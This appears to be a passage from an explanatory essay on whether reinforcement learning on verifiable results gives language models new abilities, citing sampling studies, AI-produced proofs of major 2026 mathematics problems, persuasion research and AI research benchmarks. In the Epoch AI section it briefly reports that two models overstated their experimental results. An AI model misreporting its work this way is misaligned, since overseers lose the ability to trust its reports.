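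Researchers still disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training widens it, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the narrowing worsened as training continued. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports Chen and colleagues' finding. Its method, which protects the base model's occasional successes, raised the one-try score mostly by keeping the model able to solve problems that the base model could already solve.

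Tasks that involve looking things up may differ from pure reasoning tasks. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and questions that require two searches, one after the other, such as the nationality of a film's director. They used the same 200 problems to train one copy on results and another to imitate expert solutions. They then gave each model 64 tries at 100 new questions of this kind.

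| Model | Questions solved at least once, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 77 |
| Trained to imitate expert solutions | 73 |
| Trained on results | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues say their experiment shows that training on results teaches agents new capabilities, but the gain over the starting model is too small to support that claim. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model never solved and missed one that it did, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The model trained on results solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved only one that the other model missed. With so few training examples, copying an expert's searches seems to have worked less well than practicing.

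### Getting the gain without the training

Another way to measure what the second stage adds is to leave it out and choose more carefully among the base model's own answers. A temperature near 0 does this one token at a time, but the most probable first step may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives one two-step answer a probability of 44%, and gives 28% each to two others that share a different first step. Choosing one token at a time favors the shared first step, at 56%, and so misses the most probable answer.

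In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) devised a method that favors whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer, starting at a random point, and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. It uses no answer key or further training, but generates nearly nine times as many tokens. The table shows the share of one 7-billion-weight model's answers that were correct.

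| | Contest mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model with Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Model trained on mathematics results | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone recovered two-thirds of the gain from training in mathematics, and the new sampling method recovered 87%. On programming, which the trained model had not practiced, the sampling method did better than the trained model. Much of the gain from training on results at this scale therefore comes from making the model give its better answers more consistently, as low temperature did for the chess programs.

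The AIME is harder. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the method there on a base model with 4 billion weights and found no consistent gain. They then tested how many tokens they needed to take from the trained model. Both models predicted the next token from the text so far. When their most likely tokens matched, the base model continued by itself. When they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the researchers used the trained model's choice. The table covers 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

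| Who writes the answer | Right in one try | Solved in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" after certain formulas | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where the two disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing about one token in 25 recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start that way recovered about a third of the gain. But forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule made them worse. In the mixture's successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 tries, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were opening or pausing words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that training on results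 may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, but they did not test this. When the base model used its own likeliest token at the points of disagreement, it scored only 14.7%, so training on results had supplied choices that the base model could not make that way.

With 256 tries, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say these results don't prove that training created reasoning the base model lacked.

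All these comparisons used small open models and problems that people had already solved. Nobody has shown that their findings hold for the strongest systems.

### Mathematics that nobody had done

The strongest systems have now solved problems that people could not. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they can break down. The proof shows that they can, because a smooth outside force can make the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without limit in a finite time.

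OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. Staff gave separate groups of agents, copies of a model that can act on their own, different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. When nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

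The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. A person writing 10,000 tokens a day would need about 36,000 years to write that many. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Many fast copies of a thinker could, by one argument, do what no single thinker has done, and the agents' work resembles this. But the agents also had tools and human direction, and their model was trained for more than imitation.

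How much of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from people is in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same family of problems, and Scientific American reports that the proof followed a method similar to theirs, although OpenAI's solution to the related problem was quite different. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw their work, but says it can't completely rule out that anonymized data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

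In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two large tables of numbers is a basic operation in computing, and the exponent measures how fast the work grows as the tables get larger. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so a system that had only learned what experts believe would have given that answer.

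On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on the spacing of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which independent groups checked with several programs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of joint work, in which Alpöge chose the directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he steered the work toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

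In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A model that has read every area could find a connection by imitation, pooling what people wrote much like the learner in the three-weight example, but new mathematics would have to come from somewhere else. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. But Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of an earlier one by Stepanov,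 and mathematicians have only begun to work through the proof.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a fast search might find by chance, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

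### Persuasion, research and paid work

Persuasion can't be checked like a proof, but its effect on people's behavior can be measured. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are better evidence than ratings of the arguments would be, because people gave their own money. The study compared finished systems with people, so it can't show how much the systems learned from human arguments and how much from people's ratings of their replies.

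Models have done less well at AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

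Epoch AI's test doesn't fit the idea that AI exceeds people wherever a program can check the result and falls short elsewhere. Experiments can measure a training method's gain quite objectively, but they take time and money, whereas an agent can check a step in a proof almost at once and try again. The time and money that checking takes may matter as much as whether a check exists.

Freelance work is harder to check with fixed rules. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid projects and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since ties count as successes, a system as good as the professionals should score at least 50%, so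 the models are still behind professionals on this test, although the top score rose sixteenfold in 13 months.

### Separating the ingredients

None of these results measures imitation alone. The systems learned from human text, trained on results and searched through many attempts, sometimes with thousands of agents and people choosing the direction. A few comparisons do remove one of these factors. OpenAI's solution to the problem without viscosity took about 100 agents instead of 10,000. In the summer, the company had also used an early version of Astra to solve ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. By Willison's (2026) reading of OpenAI's report, the tokens for each problem cost less than $2,000, at most about a thousandth of the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, though he notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success.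 New mathematics evidently does not require large numbers of agents, though the hardest problems may.

OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run does not report a comparison run using a model that had not been trained on results. The natural test would repeat Yue and colleagues' design with a frontier model, giving the base model and the model trained on results the same problems, tools, number of agents and proof checker. If the base model also found the proofs, imitation and search together would be enough to exceed everyone who wrote its training data.

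A failure would be harder to interpret. Suppose training on results raises the chance that one attempt succeeds from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The base model could still solve the problem in principle, but it would need 10,000 times as many attempts, which would raise the cost of a run from millions of dollars to tens of billions.
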